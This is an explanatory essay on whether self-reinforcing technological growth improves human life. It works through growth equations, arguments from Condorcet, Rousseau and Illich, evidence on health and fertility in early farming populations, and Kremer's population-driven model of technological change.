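# Self-reinforcing technological growth and its effect on the quality of life

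## Two claims about technology and who has held them

In self-reinforcing technological growth, each advance in knowledge or technique helps bring about the next. For example, better iron makes better machine tools, which make better furnaces for iron. Since the eighteenth century, many writers have claimed both that technology grows this way and that the growth makes human life better. Others have accepted the first claim but called the results a disaster.

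The two claims are logically separate. The growth claim is that knowledge, power and technology expand through a self-reinforcing process. The improvement claim is that this expansion makes lives better. The growth claim can be true where the improvement claim is false. For example, two hostile states can drive each other's weapons research forward for decades and leave everyone within range less safe. Lives can also improve without self-reinforcing growth. A village that digs a clean well loses fewer children to disease, whether or not the well helps anyone invent anything. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, because computing speed does not measure how people live and a rise in life expectancy does not establish that inventions lead to more inventions.

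### Feedback and the growth equation

A positive feedback loop is a process whose result strengthens its own cause. For example, a public address system howls when the microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes that sound louder, and the microphone picks it up again. "Positive" describes the direction of the effect and does not mean good. Negative feedback is a process whose result weakens its own cause, as when a thermostat switches off the heater once the room is warm. Most real systems contain both. The howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its maximum power.

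In technology the positive feedback may run through tools that help to make tools, through wealth that pays for research, or through a larger population with more people to have ideas. The negative feedback may come from shortages of land and fuel, or from the fact that people tend to make the easy discoveries first. A simple equation puts the balance between them into one number:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. Economists would call r an elasticity, because a one per cent increase in technology raises the speed of progress by about r per cent. If r is zero, there is no feedback, and technology gains the same amount every year. If r is above zero, progress gets faster in absolute terms as technology improves. The percentage growth rate is the speed divided by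 the level, or kA^(r−1), so it rises as technology improves if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

A worked example starts with A = 1 and k = 0.02, so technology at first grows by 2 per cent a year whatever the value of r.

| r | Growth per year when A is 1, 2 and 4 | Years at which A reaches 2, 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2%, 1.4%, 1% | 41, 100, 183 |
| 1 | 2%, 2%, 2% | 35, 69, 104 |
| 2 | 2%, 4%, 8% | 25, 37.5, 43.75 |

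With r = 1, growth is exponential, so the percentage rate stays constant and every doubling takes about 35 years. With r = 0.5, the loop is still positive, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With r = 2, growth is hyperbolic. The doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and since each interval is half the last, infinitely many fit into 50 years. The solution of the equation is A = 1/(1 − 0.02t), where t is the number of years, and A becomes infinite at year 50, when the denominator reaches zero. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must break down before then.

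Any value of r above 1 produces such a date, though it may be far off. At r = 1.1 it falls in year 500. Historical data can hardly distinguish between values of r near 1. After a century, technology that began at 1 stands at 6.2 if r is 0.9, at 7.4 if r is 1 and at 9.3 if r is 1.1, and the errors in estimates of past technology are larger than these differences. The equation has no term for quality of life, and it reduces all of technology to a single number with no natural unit. It also treats r as fixed, although r could change if the easy discoveries run out or new research methods appear.

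### Measures of the quality of life

Quality of life means how well lives go for the people living them, judged by health, lifespan, consumption, freedom, time and reported satisfaction. No single number covers all of these, so historians and economists mostly work with five partial measures.

Length of life is the best recorded measure of quality of life. Life expectancy at birth is the average age people would reach if the death rates of a given year persisted. It is very sensitive to deaths in infancy, so a life expectancy of 35 does not mean that adults died at 35. The Consilience Project, an online publisher of essays on threats to civilisation, emphasises this and argues that people who survived childhood in early societies often lived to be old. This fairly corrects a common mistake, but the gain in life expectancy is still real, since a child who survives gains decades and the parents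 are spared a death. Life expectancy does not measure the state in which people spend those years, so a decade of dementia counts the same as a decade of good health.

Adult height depends on food and disease in childhood as well as on genes, and researchers can estimate it from skeletons for periods that left no written records. Height doesn't reflect what happens to people after they stop growing, and it can't distinguish a tall slave from a tall free farmer.

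Real wages are wages divided by the prices of the things that wage earners buy. They leave out food that a family grows for itself, fuel and grazing from common land, and unpaid work in the home. They also leave out the hours and danger of the job, air quality, and the benefit of goods that did not exist earlier, such as antibiotics, which nobody could buy in 1800.

Free time, the hours left after work, chores and necessary travel, is a part of the quality of life that wages don't measure, but an unemployed person has plenty of it and may hate it. Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. It is the only one of the five measures obtained by asking people directly. Surveys of it go back only to the twentieth century, and people may rate their lives against their neighbours' or get used to conditions that an outsider would call terrible. A population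 can therefore become much healthier without its average score changing, and people then disagree about which measure to believe.

### The case that growth improves life

The Marquis de Condorcet held both claims in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795). Condorcet was a French mathematician who supported the Revolution of 1789 but came into conflict with its radical wing. He wrote the book in hiding and died soon after his arrest. In it, he asked why a philosopher should not predict humanity's future from its past, as long as he claimed no more certainty than his observations supported.

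In the last chapter, which appears in one English selection as *The Future Progress of the Human Mind*, Condorcet attributes growth partly to how ideas develop and partly to changes in society. As facts accumulate, scholars learn to classify them under more general terms, and their instruments become more precise. People of ordinary intelligence become able to understand truths that only the ablest could once grasp, and simpler methods let the ablest make further discoveries. Condorcet estimated that even in the most enlightened countries, barely one in fifty people with natural talent received the education to use it. He expected wider schooling and greater prosperity to multiply the number of discoverers, and their discoveries to lead to better machines and crops. The examples in his history include logarithms, which shortened arithmetic so much that calculations once too long to finish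 became practical. He observed that this helped every science that checks its theories against numbers. Galileo's use of the telescope similarly advanced astronomy. Condorcet thought that such causes would gain "a constantly growing momentum", which amounts to saying that r is above zero, but he had no way to tell whether it was above 1.

Condorcet expected life to improve, with less labour for more goods, an end to contagious diseases, equality between the sexes and a lifespan with no fixed limit. But he did not expect inventions alone to bring this about. He also relied on education, the decline of superstition and greater equality within and between nations. His own chapters give good reasons for this caution. In the chapter that celebrates Galileo and Kepler, he describes the same period as more disfigured by atrocities than any other, with religious massacres, the depopulation of the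 Americas and a revived slavery more barbaric than the ancient kind. In an earlier chapter, he tells how Europe lost much of its learning after the fall of Rome. So by his own account, knowledge could surge while millions of lives got worse, and its self-reinforcing growth could also break down.

Condorcet himself raised the most serious objection. If each generation lives in greater plenty, the population will grow, and it may outgrow the food supply and undo the progress. He replied that this was a long way off, that nobody could guess what people would know by then, and that they would have learned to see their duty to the unborn as giving them happiness and not merely life. His reply depended on a prediction that people would choose to have smaller families, and the English clergyman Thomas Malthus attacked it in 1798.

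Two centuries later, the improvement claim has data behind it. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker charted long falls in child deaths, poverty and violence and long rises in life expectancy and literacy, and credited them to reason, science and humanism. The data are strong evidence that life has improved on those measures in recent centuries, but weaker evidence for a general law. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky recorded the starting dates of 73 figures in the part of Pinker's book that argues for improvement. Six began before 1700, and only one, on the size of the world economy, began before 1300. Karnofsky did not offer this as a criticism, since the book is about the period after the Enlightenment. Still, technology, government, schooling and trade all changed at once during those three centuries, so this one period cannot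 show what technology does to life in general.

In his essay *Flywheels of progress*, Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, compares progress to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that is hard to start and hard to stop. He describes several overlapping loops involving technology, science, invested wealth, sound law and philosophical ideas. He argues that an economy that invests a constant share of its output at a constant return will grow exponentially, and that occasionally something shifts it into a faster mode, as farming and industry did. Over the very long run, growth would then be faster than exponential. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this pattern through population, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended it to computing. Crawford mentions an analysis in which progress is hyperbolic and would become infinite at a future date, but he supposes that some friction will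 intervene.

Crawford admits that after five years of study he does not know the root cause. Different historians have proposed science, moral values, the Enlightenment and coal. This matters because things that rise together need not all drive one another, and we cannot tell from a list of loops which of them could stop without stopping the rest. "Progress" can also mean either greater capability or better lives. His loops explain how capability might compound, but not whether the added capability did people good.

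Matt Clancy tried to answer that question directly in an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, written when he ran the innovation policy programme at the funder Open Philanthropy. He examined four decades of his own life in the United States instead of using health, income and surveys as proxies. Remote work lets him live among his extended family in Iowa. He estimates that he saves perhaps an hour a day on commuting and shopping, or 15 full days a year, and he has friends and relatives who survived illnesses that would probably have killed them when he was born. He concludes that the benefits to him far outweighed the drawbacks. This is a sample of one, as he says, and he has been fortunate. He concedes that social media may have made people less happy overall and that life without leaving home probably adds to loneliness. The essay is still useful because it explains how each technology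 affected something he values, which national averages do not show.

### Needs, compulsion and uncounted costs

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Arts and Sciences* won a prize in 1750 from the Academy of Dijon, which had asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals. Rousseau answered that souls had become corrupt as the arts and sciences advanced. Learning and refinement, he wrote, spread "garlands of flowers over the iron chains" and taught people to love their servitude. As evidence, he contrasted learned peoples who had been conquered, including those of Egypt, Greece, Rome and China, with the Spartans, Scythians and early Persians, whom he considered simple and virtuous. This evidence is poor because Rousseau chose the cases, took defeat in war as a sign of moral decay, and did not count the unlearned peoples whom others had conquered. He later called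 the work "mediocre at best".

Rousseau's next attempt, *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), was better because it contained a mechanism. He imagined people first living in huts with simple tools, few wants and much leisure, which they used to make conveniences their parents had not known. The pleasure soon faded with habit, but the conveniences became needs, and people suffered far more without them than they had ever enjoyed having them. Once people also needed one another's help, and it became advantageous to store food for two, equality gave way to property and forced labour. Rousseau blamed iron and corn above all.

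Rousseau accepted the growth claim but rejected the claim that growth improves life. He wrote that the first advances enabled people to make others more quickly, and that people became more industrious as they became more enlightened. He thought people were happiest in the age of rustic huts, after some invention but before farming, rather than at the very beginning. All this is conjecture about prehistory, and he presented it as such. His point about habit does not depend on the prehistory, however, and anyone who has gone a week without hot water can confirm part of it. That point applies best to comforts, and less well to vaccines, which still save children's lives when people take them for granted.

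The social critic Ivan Illich wrote about compulsion rather than habit, Rousseau's subject. He shared this theme with the sociologist Jacques Ellul, who saw technique as a force that escapes human choice. Illich's essay *Energy and Equity*, first published in Le Monde in 1973, contains a famous estimate that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car. According to an essay on the website Resilience that reproduces the estimate, this includes driving, sitting in traffic, parking, and the work needed to pay for instalments, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. He travelled 7,500 miles for those hours, which works out to 4.7 miles an hour, a little faster than walking. Illich added that people in countries without a transport industry walked where they wanted to go and spent 3 to 8 per cent of their society's time on traffic, compared with 28 per cent in America.

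The division is correct, but the answer depends heavily on wages. Suppose the car averages 25 miles an hour. Driving then takes 300 of the 1,600 hours, and the other 1,300 go mostly on earning the cost. If all 1,300 were paid work, a driver on twice the wage would need only 650, and his true speed would rise to about eight miles an hour. By this measure, the car is slowest for the people who earn least. The calculation also treats every mile alike, though some trips, such as driving to a better job or carrying a sick child at night, may matter more than others. But the method corrects an omission in estimates like Clancy's, which count the hours a device saves without subtracting the hours worked to pay for it.

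Illich's larger argument was that people lose the choice. He used the term "radical monopoly" for the dominance of one type of product, rather than one brand, over how people meet a basic need. Once enough people drive, planners build wide roads and distant shops, walking becomes impractical, and those who would have walked must buy cars too. This positive feedback loop can make a purchase universal without making anyone better off. Illich explained in *Tools for Conviviality* that a radical monopoly is hard to resist because even drivers who object to cars regard the pollution from one car as trivial and do not feel unfree at the wheel. He wrote that such a monopoly is generally "discovered only when it is too late".

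Illich admired some tools, such as the bicycle, which carries a person three or four times as fast as walking for a fifth of the energy, and is cheap to buy and to provide for. He objected to tools that drive out their alternatives. Harry Cleaver's *Industrialism or Capitalism?* compares Illich's critique of industrialism with Cleaver's own Marxist critique of capitalism. The difference matters for the improvement claim. If Cleaver is right, the same car or machine might do much less harm under other ownership, and the history of technology under capitalism would be a poor guide to technology in general.

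The Consilience Project objects to how progress is counted, using leaded petrol as its example. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that damages engines. But the exhaust spread a nerve poison that is most harmful to children. The last country to ban the fuel did so in 2021. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that lead exposure caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. A record of engine performance over that century would show only improvement because it would leave out these harms.

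The essay's longest example is artificial fertiliser, made by the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The essay accepts that the process largely freed humanity from the threat of famine, and that almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without it. It also accepts the growth claim, since more food led to more people, economic activity and invention. But it lists dozens of harms, including stretches of oxygen-free water where fertiliser runs off the land, nitrates in drinking water, the loss of thousands of crop varieties, and about 2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

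The list proves that a count of harvests alone is incomplete, but not that the total is negative, because the items have no common unit and the essay never weighs them against the benefits to billions of people. Some of them, such as genetically modified crops and the stresses of city life, have many causes besides fertiliser. The Consilience Project accuses Pinker and other champions of progress of choosing convenient figures, but it is open to the same charge. It observes that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. The world's population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion since then, so the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen by more than four-fifths. The essay proposes that a change should count as progress only if its makers identify its side effects and deal with them as far as they reasonably can. It does not call for giving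 up advances such as anaesthetics or the eradication of smallpox.

### Karnofsky's long-run chart

Karnofsky's essay takes a position between these camps by considering all of human history. He thinks life probably got noticeably worse when farming began, though he is not confident, and he finds the period from then until the Industrial Revolution very unclear. He thinks life has improved rapidly for humans since industrialisation and is now better than at any earlier time, including when people were foragers. He rejects both the idea of a lost paradise and the inference that a long, robust history shows that science and technology make life better, since the clear improvement covers only a few hundred years, in which growing numbers of people rose from bare subsistence to having their basic needs comfortably met.

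Little data exists from before 1700. Karnofsky found only a handful of relevant data series on Our World in Data that start before 1300. Child mortality and height look flat until 1700, and income per person rose slightly. These trends are consistent with a long period in which technology advanced and ordinary life hardly changed, but the data come from few places and do not cover slavery, the treatment of women or happiness.

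He drew a chart of average quality of life over the past 300,000 years to illustrate his judgement. The horizontal axis counts people in order of birth instead of years, because a scale in years would give nearly all the space to foragers about whom almost nothing is known. He based the height of the line mostly on the logarithm of world income per person, so each doubling of income raises it by the same amount. He added a bonus for the period before farming because he guessed that 75 per cent of people then had lived in nomadic and egalitarian groups, which he thought had advantages. He counted this as equivalent to two extra doublings of income.

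Karnofsky calls the bonus "somewhat arbitrary" and says he kept the result solidly below the present because that is his view. The dip at the start of farming and the height of the modern peak above the foragers therefore partly result from his choice. He warns that smooth stretches of the line usually reflect missing data rather than steady living conditions. He replaced an earlier version, which began three million years ago, after finding an error that had made him underestimate past populations.

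The chart's reliance on income is a deeper problem. Rousseau and Illich deny that more goods make people better off, and a chart built mainly from income assumes that they do, so it cannot settle the argument with them. The chart does succeed in laying out one informed person's beliefs for others to challenge. Karnofsky names findings that could change his mind, such as better evidence on the extent of slavery at different dates, or proof that foragers lived much worse or much better than he supposes. He left animals out of the chart. He calls factory farming a "massive negative development", and a chart of the average animal's life would probably look very different.

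## Farming: more people and poorer health

For most of human history, people lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Over the past 12,000 years, groups in several parts of the world took up farming, and almost everyone now depends on it. Most archaeologists think the first farmers had worse health than the foragers before them, and Karnofsky's chart dips at the same point. The farmers nevertheless multiplied and displaced foragers across most of the world.

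### Why numbers could grow as health declined

The usual explanation is that farming shortened the time between births. A woman who often moves camp has to carry her youngest child, so a second infant is a heavy burden. If her group settles beside its fields, she carries less, and soft foods made from grain may let her stop breastfeeding sooner, after which she is more likely to conceive. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020), farming populations grew mainly because births came closer together, not because fewer people died. Death rates may have risen, but the additional births more than made up for any extra deaths.

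Suppose a foraging mother has four children and half of them survive to become parents. The two survivors replace her and the father, so the population stays level. If a farming mother has six children and 40 per cent survive to become parents, she leaves 2.4 on average. Each generation is then a fifth larger than the last, even though each child is more likely to die young.

A tiny difference in growth rates produces a large difference in population if it lasts. If one group of 1,000 people grows by 0.01 per cent a year and another by 0.1 per cent, the first gains one person in ten years and the second gains ten, a difference nobody would notice. After 2,000 years, the first group numbers about 1,220 and the second about 7,380. If the land can feed only 1,220 people by foraging, five-sixths of the larger group would starve if they gave up their crops. Farming creates a positive feedback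 loop because it feeds more people, who clear more land and kill more game, which makes their children more dependent on farming. A larger population may also produce more inventions.

The tenfold difference in growth rates is only an illustration. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, cite genetic studies estimating that growth rates rose about fivefold in Europe, southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. At five times the foragers' rate, the second group would reach about 2,700.

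Steady growth is also a simplification. Hagen (2026) points out in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* that recent forager populations have typically grown by more than 1 per cent a year. A thousand people growing at 1 per cent would number about 440 billion after 2,000 years, so no group can have kept this up. Hagen mentions a proposal that early human populations repeatedly grew, spread into new land and then crashed. If so, farming might have raised the long-run average growth rate partly by making the crashes rarer or milder. Stored grain could have had that effect, although Wells and Stock also associate early farming with a greater risk of famine.

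Wells and Stock offer a biological explanation for why populations might grow while health worsens. A body has limited energy, which it divides between maintenance, growth, reproduction and defence against disease and predators. They propose that farming supplied more energy overall, but from a less varied diet, and that settled life exposed people to more infections. Natural selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, even if those descendants live shorter or less comfortable lives. In these conditions, it would have favoured bodies that used more energy for defence and reproduction and less for growth and maintenance, which would explain both short stature and population growth.

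Foragers who preferred their old life still had to compete with farmers for land. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) models this competition mathematically. Each group grows until it reaches the number its way of life can support. Each also loses people through contact with the other, because of violence, disease, the loss of hunting grounds or emigration, and some foragers may take up farming. In the model, farmers who start with a tenth of the foragers' numbers usually outnumber them within about 400 years.

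The researchers fitted the model to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, eastern Iberia and the Japanese island of Kyushu. To save computing time, they considered only outcomes in which the farmers survived, so the good fit does not prove that farming was bound to prevail. The spread of farming stalled south of Denmark for more than a thousand years, and some communities in Japan went back to hunting and gathering, presumably where populations were still small enough to allow it.

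Elsewhere, farming may have been a collective trap, where each person does best by joining in, though all would prefer that nobody did. A band that kept foraging could lose its land to more numerous neighbours, even if both would have been healthier without farming. This explanation assumes that people valued health and leisure more than having more surviving children. They may not have, and they left no record of their preferences.

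### The Agta as they settle

Researchers can observe a similar change among the Agta of the northern Philippines. About 1,000 Agta lived in the municipality of Palanan in 2013 and 2014. Some moved between temporary camps and lived mostly by spearfishing, hunting and gathering. Others had permanent houses and did more farming or paid work. Comparing these two groups avoids some of the problems of comparing foragers in one part of the world with farmers in another.

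Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, tested the blood of 345 Agta and compared their health and family histories across camps. More settled people had more viral and worm infections, and more of their children died. But more settled women had more births than less settled women of the same age, and greater reproductive success overall. Those who took part in farming had the same advantages. The theory requires this combination of worse health and child survival but more descendants.

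According to *Demography of grandmothering*, a case study of the Agta, settled mothers would have 7.7 children over a lifetime at the birth rates of the time, and mobile mothers 6.6. The study also gives 7.7 as the average for all Agta, which can't be right unless very few of the mothers were mobile, so one of the figures is probably a mistake. If the gap is real, settled mothers could lose a considerably larger share of their children than mobile mothers and still have more who survive. For example, if 65% of mobile mothers' children survive, settled mothers have more surviving children as long as at least 56% of theirs do.

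Settling also reduced free time. In a study led by Mark Dyble, observers recorded what 359 people in ten Agta camps were doing at four points each day. Agta who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, while those who only foraged worked about 20, according to a University of Cambridge press release. Most of the difference came from women, who left domestic tasks to work in the fields. This replaced some of their domestic work, but their total workload still rose, and women in the camps most involved in farming had half as much leisure as women in camps that only foraged.

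These studies compare people with different ways of life at one point in time rather than following the same families before and after they settle, so families who chose to settle may already have differed from those who kept moving. The foragers' short working week also depends partly on farmers. According to *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, the Agta trade about 28 per cent of their foraged food by weight, usually for rice, and get about three times as many calories as they give up. Foragers in a world without farmers could not have made that trade and might have worked longer.

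*Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between farming and births much more widely, with data on 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. It estimated that by age 60 women would typically have 4.6 children in hunter-gatherer societies, 5.6 in societies that practised simple cultivation and 4.1 in those with intensive agriculture. The margins of error overlapped widely, so women in what anthropologists label as farming societies did not clearly have more children.

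The comparison between individual women gave a different answer. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between people) in farming's share of a woman's work went with about 0.33 more children. The same increase in foraging went with about 0.35 fewer, though the evidence for this was weaker. Schooling and involvement in the cash economy also went with fewer children. These influences could hide the effect of farming in comparisons of whole societies, but the first farmers had neither schools nor wages. However, the link between farming and births was weak in some of the societies, so settling may not have raised fertility everywhere.

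### Bones from before and after farming

Skeletons provide evidence from the period itself, since long periods of hunger or illness in childhood leave adults shorter. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (Stieglitz, 2024) reports that researchers who compare hunter-gatherers with farmers often find that the farmers, especially early ones, had smaller and weaker skeletons with more signs of poor nutrition and infection.

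Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured the bones of 407 adults who lived in Central and Southeast Europe between about 7100 BC and AD 850. The first farmers were shorter and lighter on average than the foragers before them and the farmers after them. Their shins were also shorter relative to their thighs, which the researchers took as a further sign of poor growth. The recovery happened gradually over about 6,000 years, or some 240 generations of 25 years.

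Most of the early farmers in this sample belonged to a culture that archaeologists call the Linearbandkeramik, after the lines on its pottery. Within 500 years, its population spread from what is now western Hungary to France and Ukraine, even though its children often grew up in poor health. The bones and teeth of its people, especially the women, have many marks of childhood stress and disease.

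The foragers in the sample are less typical. All 52 came from two sites three kilometres apart on the Danube in Serbia, where people lived in fairly permanent settlements and ate a lot of fish. Macintosh and colleagues warn that they may not represent foragers elsewhere in Europe. If they were unusually well fed, the comparison exaggerates what people lost by taking up farming.

The timing was different in the central Mediterranean. Parkinson and colleagues estimated the heights of 361 people who lived in Italy and on nearby islands over the past 30,000 years. Average height began falling long before farming. The fall became steeper about 9,000 years ago, farming arrived about 8,100 years ago, and height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago, then began to recover. Farming may therefore have worsened a decline that was already under way.

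The same team used 5,263 radiocarbon dates to estimate how the population changed. It rose sharply when farming arrived, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then shrank for a thousand years. People were shortest near the end of that decline, so crowding alone is a poor explanation for their height. Parkinson and colleagues also cite research showing that body size, diet and infection differed much less between foragers and farmers in many other regions. Early farmers also differed from one another. Macintosh and colleagues cite a study in which people in one Linearbandkeramik group in Germany were much smaller than farmers of another culture from the same period.

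### Genes and survivors

Early farmers might have been shorter because of their ancestry. In much of Europe, farming arrived with migrants, so skeletons from before and after the change often belong to different populations. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (Martiniano, Cassidy and colleagues, 2017) predicted ancient people's heights from their DNA by adding up the small effects of more than 500,000 genetic variants. It used DNA from 14 people who lived in Portugal, along with published genomes from elsewhere in Europe and Asia. European hunter-gatherers had genes for being tall. Predicted height fell sharply when farming arrived and then rose again, probably because the farmers had children with hunter-gatherers and later with migrants from the eastern grasslands.

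Height predicted from genes fell and recovered in much the same order as actual height, which is a serious problem for the skeletal evidence. This similarity does not show how much of the change was genetic. The prediction leaves out diet and disease, and it relies on genetic effects measured in living people, which may not apply equally well to people who lived thousands of years ago.

Differences between men and women, together with the marks of childhood illness, make it likely that poor living conditions, and not only a change of ancestry, reduced height. Both sexes inherit most of the genes that affect height, so a change of ancestry should alter the height of both by similar amounts. In Central Europe, however, the signs of poor growth were stronger among early farming women, and women's height later improved more than men's. Macintosh and colleagues suggest that girls' status, access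 to food or health may have changed more than boys' did. This pattern did not hold everywhere, since women's body size in the central Mediterranean was steadier than men's.

Another objection is that damaged bones can belong to people who survived disease. Disease usually takes time to mark a skeleton, so a person who dies of an infection within days leaves undamaged bones, while someone who fights it off for years may leave damaged ones. A cemetery with more damaged bones could therefore come from a population that was better at staying alive. Archaeologists call this the osteological paradox. Wells and Stock accept the point, since a body that devotes much of its energy to fighting disease may live longer in poor condition.

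The problem affects height too. Macintosh and colleagues measured only adults, so stunted children lowered the average only if they survived. If farming had saved many frail children, average height could have fallen even as life improved. But this explanation requires child survival to have risen, and evidence from living people suggests the opposite. More children died among the settled Agta, and *When parental care hurts* (Lawson and Chen, 2025) reports that the change from foraging to farming appears to raise child deaths on average, because diseases spread more easily in denser populations. The objection is therefore stronger against counts of diseased bones than against the general finding that early farmers were in poor health.

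### Death and happiness among foragers

Even if farming made life worse, life before it was also hard. According to Hagen, average life expectancy at birth among the hunter-gatherers anthropologists have studied is about 30 years. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, it is 35.5 for women and 30.8 for men. These averages include deaths in childhood. If half of all children died at an average age of three, for example, the others would have to live to 57 on average for the overall figure to be 30.

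Any benefits of leisure and equality in forager life came with high child mortality. Lawson and Chen estimate that fewer than half of forager children reach adulthood. Mothers in the five forager populations whose averages Hagen used had about six children each, so at that rate a typical mother would lose about three. Agta children had somewhat better odds. *Demography of grandmothering* reports that 19 per cent died before their first birthday, 13.9 per cent between ages one and five, and 6 per cent between five and fifteen. About 61 per cent reached fifteen if the later figures refer to all births, or 66 per cent if they refer only to children still alive at the start of each period.

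People can still value lives that are short and dangerous. Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, asked Hadza foragers and residents of a Polish provincial town how happy they were. In 2017, 96 Hadza and 124 Poles rated their past week as sad (1), mixed (2) or happy (3). The Hadza averaged 2.91 and the Poles 2.18. In 2018, 145 Hadza (about one in eight of all Hadza) and 156 Poles answered four questions on a seven-point scale.

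The Hadza averaged 5.83, about 1.3 points more than the Poles after adjustment for age and sex. This gap is large, at 1.25 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average Hadza was happier than almost nine in ten Poles. Older Poles were less happy than younger ones, but age made no clear difference among the Hadza. The researchers suggest that equality, sharing and respect for old people may help explain the results, but they did not test these explanations.

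Their comparison with earlier surveys in twelve other places makes it harder to attribute the gap to modern life. The average was 5.68 in a Mexican city and 5.62 in an American sample, both close to the Hadza score, but only 4.02 in a Russian sample. These modern populations differed from one another by more than the Hadza differed from the Poles. National culture or the way people answer surveys could therefore matter as much as the difference between foraging and industrial life.

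The survey has other limitations. The researchers recruited some participants through earlier ones, so neither group was a random sample. Two of the four questions worked slightly differently in the two groups, so the scores are only partly comparable. The researchers were confident from experience that the Hadza understood the questions, but they did not check by asking the same question twice. A survey of adults also leaves out everyone who died in childhood.

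Finally, the Poles were not early farmers, so the study does not show whether people became less happy when they began to farm. Frackowiak and colleagues suggest a more relevant comparison, between the Hadza and two neighbouring peoples: the Datoga, who herd animals, and the Iraqw, who herd and farm.

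## World population and output over ten thousand years

The first farmers multiplied without becoming healthier, and Thomas Malthus thought something similar happened wherever people learned to grow more food. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that an unchecked population can double every 25 years, while farmers can at best add a fixed amount to the harvest in that time. Over a century, population would grow 16-fold and food at most fivefold. When food is plentiful, people marry earlier and more of their children survive, so the population rises until food is scarce again. Hunger, disease and later marriage then stop the growth.

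Economists call an economy Malthusian if better technology increases the population but leaves income per person near its old level. This is negative feedback, because abundance makes the population grow until the abundance is gone. But a larger population also contains more potential inventors, which could turn Malthus's pessimistic argument into a theory of accelerating progress.

### Kremer's model

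Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), combined Malthus's argument with the fact that ideas, unlike food, don't get used up. A million farmers can use the same plough design, which takes no more work to invent for a million users than for one. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

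The model starts with an equation for output:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is the amount of land. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which output rises when population rises by one per cent. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1. Income per person, y, is then Y/p, or A p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land. If α is 2/3, eight times as many people produce only four times as much, so each person has half the income.

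Malthus's argument supplies the next step. Above some level of income, ȳ, population grows, and below it, population shrinks. If this adjustment is fast, income stays at ȳ, and population depends only on technology:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at 2/3, the exponent is 3, so a doubling of technology leads to eight times as many people with the same income as before. Kremer then assumes that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors, where g is the research productivity of each person:

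(dA/dt)/A = gp

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)] p

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, p. Multiplying both sides by p makes the speed of growth proportional to p². This is the basic growth equation with population in place of technology and r equal to 2, so growth is hyperbolic.

The model doesn't imply that more populous countries grow faster. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from the whole world.

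A more serious question is whether inventions get harder to make. The economist Charles Jones proposed replacing the research equation with dA/dt = gpA^φ, where φ measures how much existing technology helps inventors. Kremer's simple version has φ equal to 1. If φ is 0, each inventor adds the same absolute amount whatever came before, so a one per cent improvement takes more work as technology advances. The population growth rate still rises in this case, in proportion to p^(2/3) when α is 2/3, because the number of inventors grows fast enough to make up for the difficulty. With that α, the growth rate rises for any φ above −2, so feedback through population can make growth explosive even when feedback through knowledge alone is weak.

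### The world series and the separated regions

Kremer first tested the model on estimates of world population since one million BC. Some of his figures appear below. The last column shows the growth rate divided by population in billions, which the model implies should be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
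| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

Across all 37 periods, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62 per cent when Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, but the estimated effect hardly changed. Growth also rose with population in three other published population series.

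The fit is weaker for ancient times. The ratio of the growth rate to population was about ten times as high in 5000 BC as in 1960. This barely affects the overall fit because all ancient growth rates were tiny. Kremer found signs of a change around 200 BC and suggested that early populations also grew by settling empty land.

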